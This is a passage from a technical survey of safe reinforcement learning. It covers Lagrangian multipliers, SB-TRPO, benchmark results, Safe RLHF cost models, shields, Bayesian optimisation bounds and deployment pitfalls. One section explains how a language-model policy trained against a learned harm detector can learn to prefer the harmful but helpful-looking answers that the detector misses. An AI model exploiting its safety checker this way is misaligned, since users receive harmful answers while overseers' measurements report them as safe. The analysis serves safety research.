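The method's weakness is that the multiplier λ adjusts late. Suppose the limit is a cost of 25 per episode, and the robot stays within it only when λ is at least 1. While the robot can barely move, its cost is low and λ stays at 0. Then it learns to run, and the cost jumps to 75. If each update adds 0.002 for every unit of excess, λ rises by 0.1 at a time and the robot stays over the limit for ten updates. Achiam and colleagues saw this happen in 2017, when a primal-dual learner exceeded its limit soon after the four-legged robot learned to run.

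Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated updating the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety cost, as a control engineering problem. The multiplier usually depends on the accumulated excess of the cost over its limit. They added a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. For example, with a weight of 0.02 on the current excess, an excess of 50 would raise the multiplier by 1 immediately.

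Researchers are still trying to reduce the oscillations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and includes the earlier update rules as special cases. Other methods train a network to set a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this can make the oscillations worse, partly because the network may give a high multiplier to safe states near a hazard as well as to the hazard itself.

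### SB-TRPO: reducing cost and raising reward in one step

In December 2025, Wagner and colleagues published a method for the cost threshold they advocate, which is zero. Older methods do badly at this threshold. In Lagrangian methods, the multiplier can only rise because no policy has a cost below zero, and CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps.

Those recovery steps can lead a policy to avoid risky states instead of learning to act safely in them. For example, a robot whose goal lies beyond a ledge can reduce its risk by staying away from the ledge or by learning to walk past it carefully. Wagner and colleagues construct a two-state example of this kind in which CPO never visits the risky state more often than it did at the start, so its reward stays below that of the best safe policy.

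SB-TRPO instead asks for only part of the possible cost reduction at each update. It proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the step that would raise reward the most and the step that would lower cost the most, both within the same size limit.
2. It requires a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments.
3. It mixes the two steps, using as much of the reward step as this requirement allows.

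Suppose SB-TRPO must reduce cost by 3, and the cost step would lower it by 4 while the reward step would raise it by 2. SB-TRPO would then mix five parts cost step with one part reward step, which changes the cost by (5 × −4 + 2)/6 = −3. If the reward step alone lowered cost by 3 or more, SB-TRPO would use only the reward step.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, for small processes with exact calculations, an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The neural version has no such guarantee, so they tested it against ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, all with a cost limit of zero. Each method had 20 million training steps and five runs per task. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for four of the tasks and five of the other methods.

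| Method | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 8.0 | 2.4 / 18 | 49 / 0.87 |
| CPO | 0.96 / 0.98 | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −3.8 / 0.016 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 / 18 | −0.65 / 9.3 | 0.11 / 17 | 21 / 6.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 / 22 | −0.47 / 27 | 2.8 / 42 | 40 / 6.5 |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 / 3.9 | −0.29 / 35 | 6.5 / 88 | 20 / 3.0 |
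| P3O | 7.6 / 11 | 0.30 / 15 | 0.05 / 36 | 110 / 0.22 |

SB-TRPO offers a good compromise between reward and safety on most of these tasks, but other methods sometimes do better. On Swimmer Velocity, P3O earned more than twice SB-TRPO's reward at a quarter of the cost. CPO was safer on Point Goal, though its reward was negative. Results also varied widely between runs. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 18 on Car Circle has a standard deviation of 33.

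An average cost of 18 is far from the method's target of zero. SB-TRPO had no violations in 68% of episodes on Point Goal and 66% on Car Goal, so about a third of episodes were unsafe on both. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

### Violations during training and after it

The largest comparison of 2026, *CRAX* by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, measures the two separately. They ran the whole simulation on graphics processors and finished in two weeks what would have taken close to a year on Safety Gymnasium. They trained seven safe learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten runs of 500 million steps each. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

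| Method | Settings where the final policy was safe | Settings where it had the highest reward of the safe policies |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| PPO with the Stooke price rule | 79% | 1 of 24 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 of 24 |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 12% | 2 of 24 |

For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also calculated the average excess during training on the easiest level. With Ĉ(t) as the measured cost after t steps of a run of length T, this is

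$$\frac{1}{\tau T}\int_0^T \max\{\hat C(t)-\tau,\ 0\}\,dt.$$

Safe periods do not offset unsafe ones. A value of 1 means that the average excess was as large as the limit itself.

P3O learned fastest but had the largest excess on every task except one. On a task where a humanoid robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit, its excess was above 1, although its final policy was safe. Both Lagrangian methods also broke the limit during training on that task and met it at the end. FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned to walk. The Stooke rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier had a smaller excess than plain PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, as intended.

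These differences would matter a great deal on a physical robot. At the simulator's rate of one step every 0.015 seconds, a humanoid robot would need 87 days to take 500 million steps. The formula also understates the harm somewhat, because Ĉ(t) is an average over episodes, and low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones at the same point in training.

Some rankings depend on details unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced the maximum size of PPO's updates, three methods that had earned rewards of 25 to 34 on Point Push earned about 81, overtaking FOCOPS. Results from only a few runs can also mislead. With three runs, the margin of error was about 40% of the average result, and on two tasks the first three runs happened to agree closely but later runs did not.

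In the main tests, the learner received exact readings of its body and surroundings. When it had only camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, and staying within the limit became harder on the other three.

Robots that act on camera images and written instructions have a similar gap between success and safety. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked simulated runs for excessive force, disturbed objects and other damage that success scores don't measure. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

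### Cost models for language models

A simulator can compute whether a robot has touched a hazard, but there is no formula for whether a language model's answer is harmful. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give only one overall preference for each pair, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves.

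In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately by helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each one as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C, whose score is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Separating the judgements made the task clearer, and annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

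Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to have a cost score of at most zero. Standard reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d,$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer and d a safety margin. They enforced this limit with an adjustable Lagrangian price.

This limit applies to the average score, not to the share of harmful answers. If 95 answers score −2 and five score +10, the average is −1.4, which satisfies a margin of 1 even though 5% of the answers are harmful. An operator who allows at most 1.5% harmful answers would still have to count them.

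Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds, and from the second round they added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. On a test set with many such prompts, human annotators judged 53% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful. The adjustable weight on cost gave a better balance than any of the seven fixed weightings of reward against cost.

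The cost model was much less reliable than these results might suggest. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. A 14% error rate is far too high to certify a harm rate of 1.5%, and a policy may also learn to exploit the errors during training. The 2.5% figure is credible because people, not the cost model, judged the answers.

Safe RLHF limits the harm of the finished model. During training, harmful answers go to annotators and scoring models rather than users. If a firm used the same method to train on live conversations, the method would not ensure that each intermediate version stayed within the limit.

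Later work changes the constraint or the way of enforcing it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the method to models that handle images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other successors:

- HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence Seldonian guarantee.
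- RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.
- SafeDPO gets rid of the reinforcement learning stage and solves the problem by supervised learning.

The 2026 paper's method balances reward against cost while the language model writes its answer, so the model doesn't need retraining. The result still depends on how well the cost model detects harm.

### Shields on a small grid

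All these methods train a policy to avoid harm, but the policy may still choose a harmful action. A shield is a separate program that checks actions before the system carries them out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield from a formal rule and a model of the environment.

Take a robot on the following grid, with the rule that it must never enter the pit.

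| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Start | Floor | Floor | Goal |
| Bottom row | Floor | Ice | Ice | Pit |

In the model, the robot moves as it chooses on the floor, but on ice it may slide one cell to the right whatever it does. A robot on ice has not broken the rule, but it may already be unable to avoid the pit.

To find the cells from which the robot can stay safe, the algorithm starts with W₀, all the cells that obey the rule now, and removes cells in repeated passes:

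$$W_{i+1} = \{s \in W_i : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_i\}.$$

The first pass removes the ice in column 3, because every action there may end in the pit. The second removes the ice in column 2, because every action there may end in column 3. The third pass removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The robot can stay safe if it starts in any of the four top cells or in the bottom cell of column 1.

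The shield allows an action only if every possible result is in this final set, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the winning region. It therefore blocks moving down from columns 2, 3 and 4, and moving right from the bottom cell in column 1. A simpler filter that blocked only direct moves into the pit would let the robot step onto the ice, where no action is safe.

Whether a state is safe also depends on the policy being followed. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never breaks a limit. The bottom cell in column 1 is outside the feasible set of a policy that always moves right, but it is in the winning region because another policy could stay safe from there. Hao and colleagues train a network to estimate a policy's future risk and use the estimate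 to guide learning. In an emergency-braking test, their policy stayed safe from every starting state they tried.

#### A water tank

Rules can also cover timing. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The inflow valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open, the outflow is 0 to 1 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, where G(level < 100) means the level is always below 100.

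The shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would raise the level to 99. The shield took less than a second to compute, and learners that used it found the best policy considerably faster than those that didn't.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Replacement works even with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. However, a learner trained this way may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In a driving simulation, a shielded neural learner never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

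### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system obeys its rule at every step, during training and afterwards, however the learner chooses its actions. The learner may be a neural network of any size, because the proof doesn't examine it. They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. The guarantee has no failure probability, but it does have conditions:

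- **A complete model:** Everything that the real environment can do must be possible in the model. The model may be coarse, and it may include events that never happen, though these make the shield block more actions.
- **Correct readings:** The shield must know which state of the model the system is in.
- **A safe start:** The system must begin in the winning region.
- **Control of the action:** The system must carry out the action that the shield allows.
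- **An adequate rule:** The proof covers only what the rule forbids. A robot that never enters the pit may still hit a person.

Formal verification shows that the rule follows from the model, not that the model is true. If the tank's valve can in fact let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres may raise the level to 102 and overflow the tank, even with a correctly verified shield. Mathematically, any event that the model rules out counts as a win for the shield, so the proof gives no guarantee after such an event.

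The need for a model also limits where shields are practical. The tank example needs 602 states, and that number multiplies as the rules and environment become more complex. An assistant's operator could shield a few well-defined actions, such as deleting a file, but nobody has a complete model of what users will do after reading an answer.

### Probabilistic and learned shields

A worst-case shield treats every possible event as if it will happen. If the robot on the grid slid only 1% of the time, the shield would still keep it off the ice. A probabilistic shield allows actions whose risk is below a limit, so with a limit of 2% the robot could step onto the ice next to the pit and straight off again. As with any per-step limit, the risk adds up if the robot does this repeatedly.

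When no model is available, the learner can estimate the risk from data, but it then needs data from near the unsafe states. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a policy together with a boundary around the unsafe states, and calculates a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. The learner still broke safety rules during training, mostly early on. Stricter rules led to more violations and longer training.

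*CAPSULE* (2026) learns a model of the robot's movement from recorded data, then uses it to adjust risky actions. Over a million steps on several simulated robots, it had far fewer violations than competing methods, but still had some. These counts come from test episodes run after each update, so they exclude violations during training episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which uses learned critics to estimate risk, counts violations cumulatively throughout training, which is a better measure of safe exploration.

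Frequent interventions can also disrupt learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a safe controller took over abruptly whenever the learner came too close to danger. The data then jumped between the learner's behaviour and the controller's, and the critic's errors grew until training became unstable. The paper proposes blending the two smoothly instead.

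*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) has the best recent result. It gives the learner an emergency action called Shield and teaches it which emergency action to choose. Its final policies had no violations in tests on a grid and on a simulated car, while two rival methods had many. The car task does not satisfy one of the theory's assumptions, so the only evidence of safety on that task comes from the test episodes.

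## When the safety model is wrong

Confidence bounds account for random sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, but not for systematic error, which shifts the whole estimate and stays the same size however much data the operator collects.

Suppose the assistant's operator replaces human reviewers with an automatic detector that catches 70% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If a variant's true harm rate is 1.7%, above the 1.5% threshold, the detector flags only about 0.7 × 1.7% = 1.2% of its answers. The operator approves the variant if the exact 95% upper bound on the flagged rate is below 1.5%.

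| Requests in the trial | Chance of approving the unsafe variant |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% |

The rule should approve an unsafe variant at most 5% of the time. When the safety model is wrong, more data make the rule approve unsafe variants more often, because the margin for random error narrows around an incorrect estimate.

### Detector error

If a detector flags a share s of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, a variant with harm rate h has a reported rate of

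$$r = s\,h + f\,(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

The two kinds of mistake can cancel out. With s at 70% and f at 0.5%, the detector reports 1.7% for the variant above, which happens to be correct. But it reports 0.85% for a much safer variant whose true rate is 0.5%.

The operator needs to know s, the detector's catch rate, to use the correction, and measuring it takes many human labels. At a harm rate of 1.7%, reviewers must read about 5,900 randomly chosen answers to find 100 harmful ones. If the detector caught 70 of those, its true catch rate could be roughly 9 points above or below 70%. A cautious operator would use the low end, 61%, which corrects a reported harm rate of 1.2% to almost 2%.

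Those 5,900 labels would also give a direct estimate of the variant's harm rate, so the detector saves work only if its catch rate carries over to later variants. It may not carry over, because a detector that recognises rude replies but misses wrong drug doses will catch a smaller share of harm from a variant that states doses more often. Comparing the variant with the baseline helps if the detector catches the same share of harm from both, but the measured difference still understates the true one. At a 70% catch rate, a true difference of 0.7 points would appear as about 0.49, so the variant could pass a margin of 0.5.

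### Wrong smoothness bounds

SafeOpt certifies new settings using intervals that extend β standard deviations on each side of its estimate. β depends on how complex the unknown curve could be, which is usually measured by a norm that is larger for curves that are higher or change faster. Under the bell-shaped kernel from the earlier example, a curve that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2 has a norm of at least 1.5, and one that falls that far over a distance of 0.5 has a norm of at least 4.1.

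The operator must supply an upper limit B on this norm. A valid choice of β is then

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{\det(I+K/\sigma^2)}{\delta}\right)},$$

where R limits the noise, σ² is the noise variance that the model uses, and K contains the kernel values between past trials. The second term allows for noise, while B allows for the shape of the curve between the measured points.

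In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when B is wrong. They generated 100 random curves with a norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on each curve, with 20 trials per run and δ at 1%. The first row of the table uses a fixed β of 2, a common shortcut in practice. The last row is their own method, LoSBO.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst curve | Runs that never started exploring |
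|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

With B at 2.5, SafeOpt failed in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst curve, 13 times the permitted rate. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every curve that fits the assumptions. The failure rate averaged over all the curves was below 1%, so an engineer who tested the method on many simulated machines might conclude that it met its target, even though the real machine may behave like the worst curve.

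#### Why a very large bound stops exploration

Choosing an enormous B would avoid unsafe trials but make learning too slow. Before SafeOpt can certify any new setting, the lower bound at its starting point must be above the safety floor. Suppose the true value there is 0.3 above the floor, the noise variance is 0.01, and the model's initial standard deviation is 1. After n trials at that point, the standard deviation is about 0.1/√n, so even without the noise term the learner needs

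$$B \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt n} < 0.3.$$

The learner needs one trial before it can leave its starting point if the bound B is 2.5, 12 if B is 10, and 45 if B is 20. Doubling the bound roughly quadruples the number of trials. If B is 20, a run of 20 trials would end before the learner could move.

A careful engineer cannot easily find a value in between. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) states that there is currently no reliable way to derive a limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

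### Three repairs

#### Using only a limit on the slope

LoSBO keeps the Gaussian process for choosing which setting to try next, but does not use it to decide what is safe. If a trial at x gives the result y, LoSBO certifies every setting x′ for which

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge \tau.$$

E is the largest possible measurement error, and L is the steepest possible slope, as in SafeOpt. The rule is the same as SafeOpt's, except that y − E replaces the Gaussian process's lower bound, so every certified setting is safe if E and L are correct. This guarantee has no failure probability, and a badly chosen kernel or β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

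An engineer may be able to get L from the physics of a machine or from a detailed simulation. Estimating it from live trials is circular, because choosing safe trials already requires L. Suppose a trial result is 0.4 above the floor, E is 0.1, and the engineer sets L to 1. LoSBO then certifies settings up to 0.3 away. If the true slope can reach 2, a setting at that distance could perform 0.3 below the floor.

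In the experiments, Fiedler, Menn and their co-authors calculated L from the true curve and added 10%, which no operator could do with an unknown system. The zero in the table therefore shows that LoSBO is safe when L is right. The method also needs a firm limit on the noise, which normally distributed noise does not have. There is no proof that it will find the best reachable setting.

#### Estimating the norm from data

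*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm during the search. The norm of the fitted curve is usually too low at first, because a few trials reveal only part of the true curve's variation. PACSBO therefore uses a neural network, trained on artificial curves with known norms, to predict the true norm from the norm of the fit and the density of the trials. It then generates many random curves that pass through the data and checks whether the prediction is at least their average norm plus a margin for sampling error. If the check still fails after a set number of random curves, PACSBO multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

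For a curve with a true norm of 1, the check required a bound of 5.7 after five samples, 3.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 50. The method therefore starts cautiously and explores more freely as it learns. In one simulation with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt used a bound of 0.4 and made unsafe trials. PACSBO started from a similarly optimistic assumption and stayed safe. PACSBO also tuned a real pendulum for 15 trials without a failure.

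The estimate is valid only if the true norm is no higher than the average norm of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the true norm is very large and there are few samples. For example, the data don't show a narrow dip between two measured settings. They give a probabilistic guarantee for the norm estimate under this assumption, but leave a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

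#### Correcting the margin after each violation

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop all assumptions about the shape of the safety curve. In exchange, they allow a chosen share of trials to be unsafe. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score e of excess violations:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,(u_t - a).$$

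Here u_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the size of the adjustment, and a is slightly below the permitted share. A higher score gives a larger β. Once the score reaches 1, β is infinite and the learner may use only the settings it knew to be safe at the start.

Suppose the operator permits 10 unsafe trials in 100, η is 1 and the score starts at 0. The formula for a then gives about 8%. Two unsafe trials in a row raise the score to 1.84, and the learner must make 11 safe trials before it can explore again. It makes at most 10 unsafe trials in the 100, whatever the curve looks like.

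The method still needs a known safe setting and a report after each trial on whether that trial was safe. If those reports are noisy, it also needs a known limit on how often large errors occur, and the guarantee then has some probability of failing. The guarantee limits the number of violations, regardless of their severity. When the score is 0, β is also 0, so the learner starts with no safety margin.

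A robot that could injure someone needs a method that prevents even the first violation. Of these assumptions that such a method could rely on, engineers can check the slope limit most easily.

### Interference between users

Most trials assume that one user's treatment does not affect another user's outcome. If someone gets bad investment advice from a variant of the assistant and passes it on to a friend who uses the baseline, the friend's loss may count against the baseline. The variant then looks safer than it is, and a larger trial would have the same problem.

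In *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, Kim, Byun and Jang (2026) study a ride-hailing firm that can pay drivers extra to work in certain zones. The payments attract drivers but may draw them away from neighbouring zones. The firm wants to maximise trips while limiting the number lost in the zones where riders already wait longest.

The firm has a log of half-hour periods in which it chose the paid zones at random. Kim and colleagues assume that a zone's result depends on whether the zone itself is paid and on the share of its neighbours that are paid. Even with this assumption, the log may contain almost no data on the plan the firm wants to test. Suppose the plan leaves a zone unpaid while four of its six neighbours are paid. If each zone had a 10% chance of being paid, this combination would occur about once in 900 periods, and half of a six-month log has only 480.

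#### The bias bound

Their method, ESGuard, fills such gaps by fitting a line to results at nearby shares and extending it to the share that the plan requires. If the true relation is curved, the line gives the wrong answer. For a line evaluated at share e, the error is at most

$$b = \frac{M}{2}\sum_r |w_r|\,(e_r - e)^2,$$

where e_r is the share of paid neighbours in period r, w_r is the weight that the fitted line gives to that period's result, and M limits how sharply the true relation can curve.

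Suppose half of the usable periods have two paid neighbours out of six, the other half have three, and the firm needs an estimate for four. Extending the line to four gives the periods with two a total weight of −1 and the periods with three a total weight of 2. The bound is M/2 × (1 × 0.333² + 2 × 0.167²), or M/12. If M is 12 trips, the estimate could be wrong by one trip per half-hour. Another year of data at the same two shares would not change this bound.

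ESGuard adds up these bounds over the protected zones, along with similar bounds for the estimates of what would happen without payments. It subtracts the total from the plan's estimated effect, then subtracts a margin for random error that covers all candidate plans at once. It picks the plan with the highest estimated gain among those that still meet the limit. If no plan both meets the limit and has a positive estimated gain, the firm changes nothing.

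#### The ride-hailing simulation

Kim and colleagues built a simulator from 3.1 million New York trips, with 232 zones and 46 protected ones. They took demand and waiting times from real records but chose what effects the payments would have, so they could count violations exactly. The table shows results with six months of data, in a scenario where only the protected zones lose trips to their neighbours.

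| Rule | Unsafe selections | Runs with no change | Average gain in trips per half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 755 of 4,722 | 2% | 307 |
| Estimate with margin for random error | 26 of 3,697 | 23% | 214 |
| ESGuard, with bias bound added | 2 of 3,571 | 26% | 176 |

Most of the improvement comes from the margin for random error, which cuts the share of unsafe selections from 16% to 0.7%. The bias bound reduces it further, to 0.06%, and lowers the number of trips by another 38 per half-hour.

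The theory requires M to be a true upper limit, but ESGuard estimates it from the other half of the log. In the simulation, the estimate was at least as high as the sharpest curvature in only 48% of protected zones. The results were still good, partly because most of the errors that the estimate failed to cover made plans look more harmful than they were. Kim and colleagues caution that errors are not guaranteed to go in this direction.

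#### Spillovers that the model omits

The protection depends much more on knowing which zones affect each other. In another test, the losses followed riders' routes, which connect distant zones, but ESGuard modelled only effects between adjacent zones. Across two scenarios, 1,286 of its 2,300 selections were unsafe. The bias bound did not help because it covers errors in the shape of a modelled effect, and these effects were missing from the model.

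An optional check looks for effects the model leaves out by testing whether the model's errors are related to payments two zones away or in the previous period. It raised an alarm in 55% to 84% of runs when spillovers reached beyond adjacent zones or lasted into the next period. When spillovers followed riders' routes, it raised an alarm in only 36% of runs, and 40% of the selections made in the other runs were unsafe. When busier neighbours had more influence, it raised an alarm in 5% of runs, the same as when the model was correct.

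Giving ESGuard the correct map of riders' routes removed the systematic error but left a lot of random error. The margin was typically 18 times the permitted loss, so ESGuard made no change in 98% of runs. Under the correct model, almost no plan had enough data to support it, which had not been apparent under the wrong model.

A firm can also reduce interference by designing the trial so that connected users or zones get the same version. Kim and colleagues cite a pricing experiment at Airbnb in which this reduced the bias.

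### Changing conditions

A harm rate measured last month can be wrong today even if the detector and the model are perfect. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) calculate how much wider a confidence bound must be when conditions change by a known amount. They measure the change by C, the sum over all rounds of how far the average costs are from fixed reference values. If a variant's harm rate is 1 percentage point higher than usual for 10,000 requests, C is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

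With K arms, m constraints and T rounds in total, the difference between an arm's measured cost and its true average over all T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(TKm/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C}{N} + \frac{C}{T},$$

where N is the number of times the learner has tried that arm. The first term covers random error and the other two cover change. The table shows the allowance for change when C is 100 and T is 100,000.

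| Requests sent to the variant | Allowance for change |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 10.1 percentage points |

The allowance is large for a small trial because the formula uses only the total amount of change, so it has to cover the possibility that all the change fell on the few requests the variant answered. If conditions keep changing at a steady rate, C grows in proportion to T and the allowance never shrinks to zero, even when the variant keeps a fixed share of traffic.

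Operators rarely know C, so Stradi and colleagues give an algorithm that works without it. The algorithm keeps the total excess over the limits to roughly √T + C, and safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones in that total. Individual rounds may still be unsafe, and the algorithm requires one arm that stays strictly within every limit in every round.

#### Withdrawn traffic removes evidence

N counts only the requests that the variant has answered, so it stops growing when the operator withdraws the variant. Suppose a variant with a true harm rate of 1.2% produces 20 harmful answers in its first 1,000 and the operator stops the trial. Its measured rate then stays at 2% indefinitely. If a variant with a true rate of 2% produces only 12 harmful answers in its first 1,000, it stays in use and the operator sees the mistake in later data. Overestimates of harm therefore last longer than underestimates.

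That is better for users than the reverse, but the operator may permanently reject a good variant because it had bad luck or started in a difficult week. The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues avoids this by trying every arm a fixed number of times at the start, about 1,000 each in a run of a million rounds. It runs these trials whether or not the arm is safe, and they add to the bound on violations. An assistant's operator could instead run the withdrawn variant in shadow, as Roblox did with its search model, so that reviewers could judge its current answers without users seeing them. This would not show how users react.

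### Delayed harm

When harm appears after a delay, an operator can attribute it to the wrong version. Suppose the assistant's operator randomly reassigns users every day, half to the variant and half to the baseline. The variant harms 4% of its users and the baseline 1%, but the harm appears a day later, and the operator records it against whichever version the user has by then. Both versions have a measured harm rate of 2.5%, and a longer trial makes that figure more precise without correcting it. Keeping each user on one version avoids this error.

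Kim and colleagues simulated payments that still affected trips in the next half-hour period. ESGuard made 10 unsafe selections out of 761 when this effect was weaker and 91 out of 858 when it was stronger. Violations became more common with more data because the margin for random error shrank, while the error from leaving the effect out of the model remained. Adding the previous period's payments to the model reduced unsafe selections under the stronger effect to 2 of 287.

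This repair works because the delay is short and its length is known. The simulation omits slower effects, such as drivers' response to a lasting pay rise, which Kim and colleagues note can take about two months.

### Cost models under optimisation

A learned cost model can be fairly accurate on ordinary answers but much less accurate on the answers a policy chooses after training against it. Suppose 10% of the assistant's draft answers are harmful and the cost model rates 14% of those as safe. Then 1.4% of all drafts are harmful answers that the model misses. If these answers tend to look especially helpful, as a confident but wrong drug dose might, training can lead the policy to choose them more often.

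If the assistant writes 16 drafts and sends the most helpful one that passes the cost model, there is a 20% chance that at least one harmful draft passes. With 100 drafts, the chance is 76%. If the harmful drafts that pass always look the most helpful, users receive harmful answers at these same rates, even though the cost model rates every answer sent as safe. Reinforcement learning searches over far more answers than this.

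In the ride-hailing simulation, Kim and colleagues fitted a simple model of gains and losses that assumed paid neighbours had the same effect on every zone. About a third of the candidate plans generated with this model were unsafe. A rule that relied on the model's predictions of harm selected an unsafe plan in 2,415 of 4,800 runs. Making the limit on predicted harm several times stricter still left about half of the selections unsafe. In a second scenario, where every zone could lose trips, the rule's selections reduced total trips by an average of 245 per half-hour. A model with a separate effect for each zone cut the share of unsafe candidates to 1–2%.

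Some of the excess harm in the first scenario arises because high-gain plans tend to hurt the protected zones even when the model is accurate. An optimiser will still favour such plans whenever the model underestimates their harm.

Fresh test data can remove the winner's curse, but it will not fix this problem if the same cost model labels the data, because the model will miss the same harmful answers. The operator needs people or an independent method to judge a sample of the new policy's answers, as Dai and colleagues did in Safe RLHF.

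### Irreparable harm and abstention

The assistant's operator could send 500 requests a day to an untested variant only because each harmful answer counted as one unit of harm. If one answer could cause 1,000 units of harm, the operator could send only one request every two days with the same slack, and none at all if the harm from one answer had no upper limit.

Liaw and Plaut do not assume a known maximum, or the related condition that the baseline has a known amount of slack. In their model, the learner either commits, by following an existing policy, or abstains for a reward of zero. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. They prove that a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations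 are common enough.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the logarithm of the number of rounds.
2. It abstains in every situation outside this region.
3. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that committing there is harmful.

For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 the expected loss from a single mistake is at most about 14. Inside the region, the algorithm acts without waiting for proof of safety and accepts limited mistakes in order to learn. It abstains to avoid unlimited ones.

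Average regret shrinks towards zero if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but this can take a very long time. With one feature, the main term of the regret bound grows as T^(2/3) (ln T)^2, where T is the number of rounds. At a million rounds this is about 1.9 million, ignoring constant factors, while a learner that always abstained could lose at most 1 million. With ten features, the exponent of T rises to 11/12.

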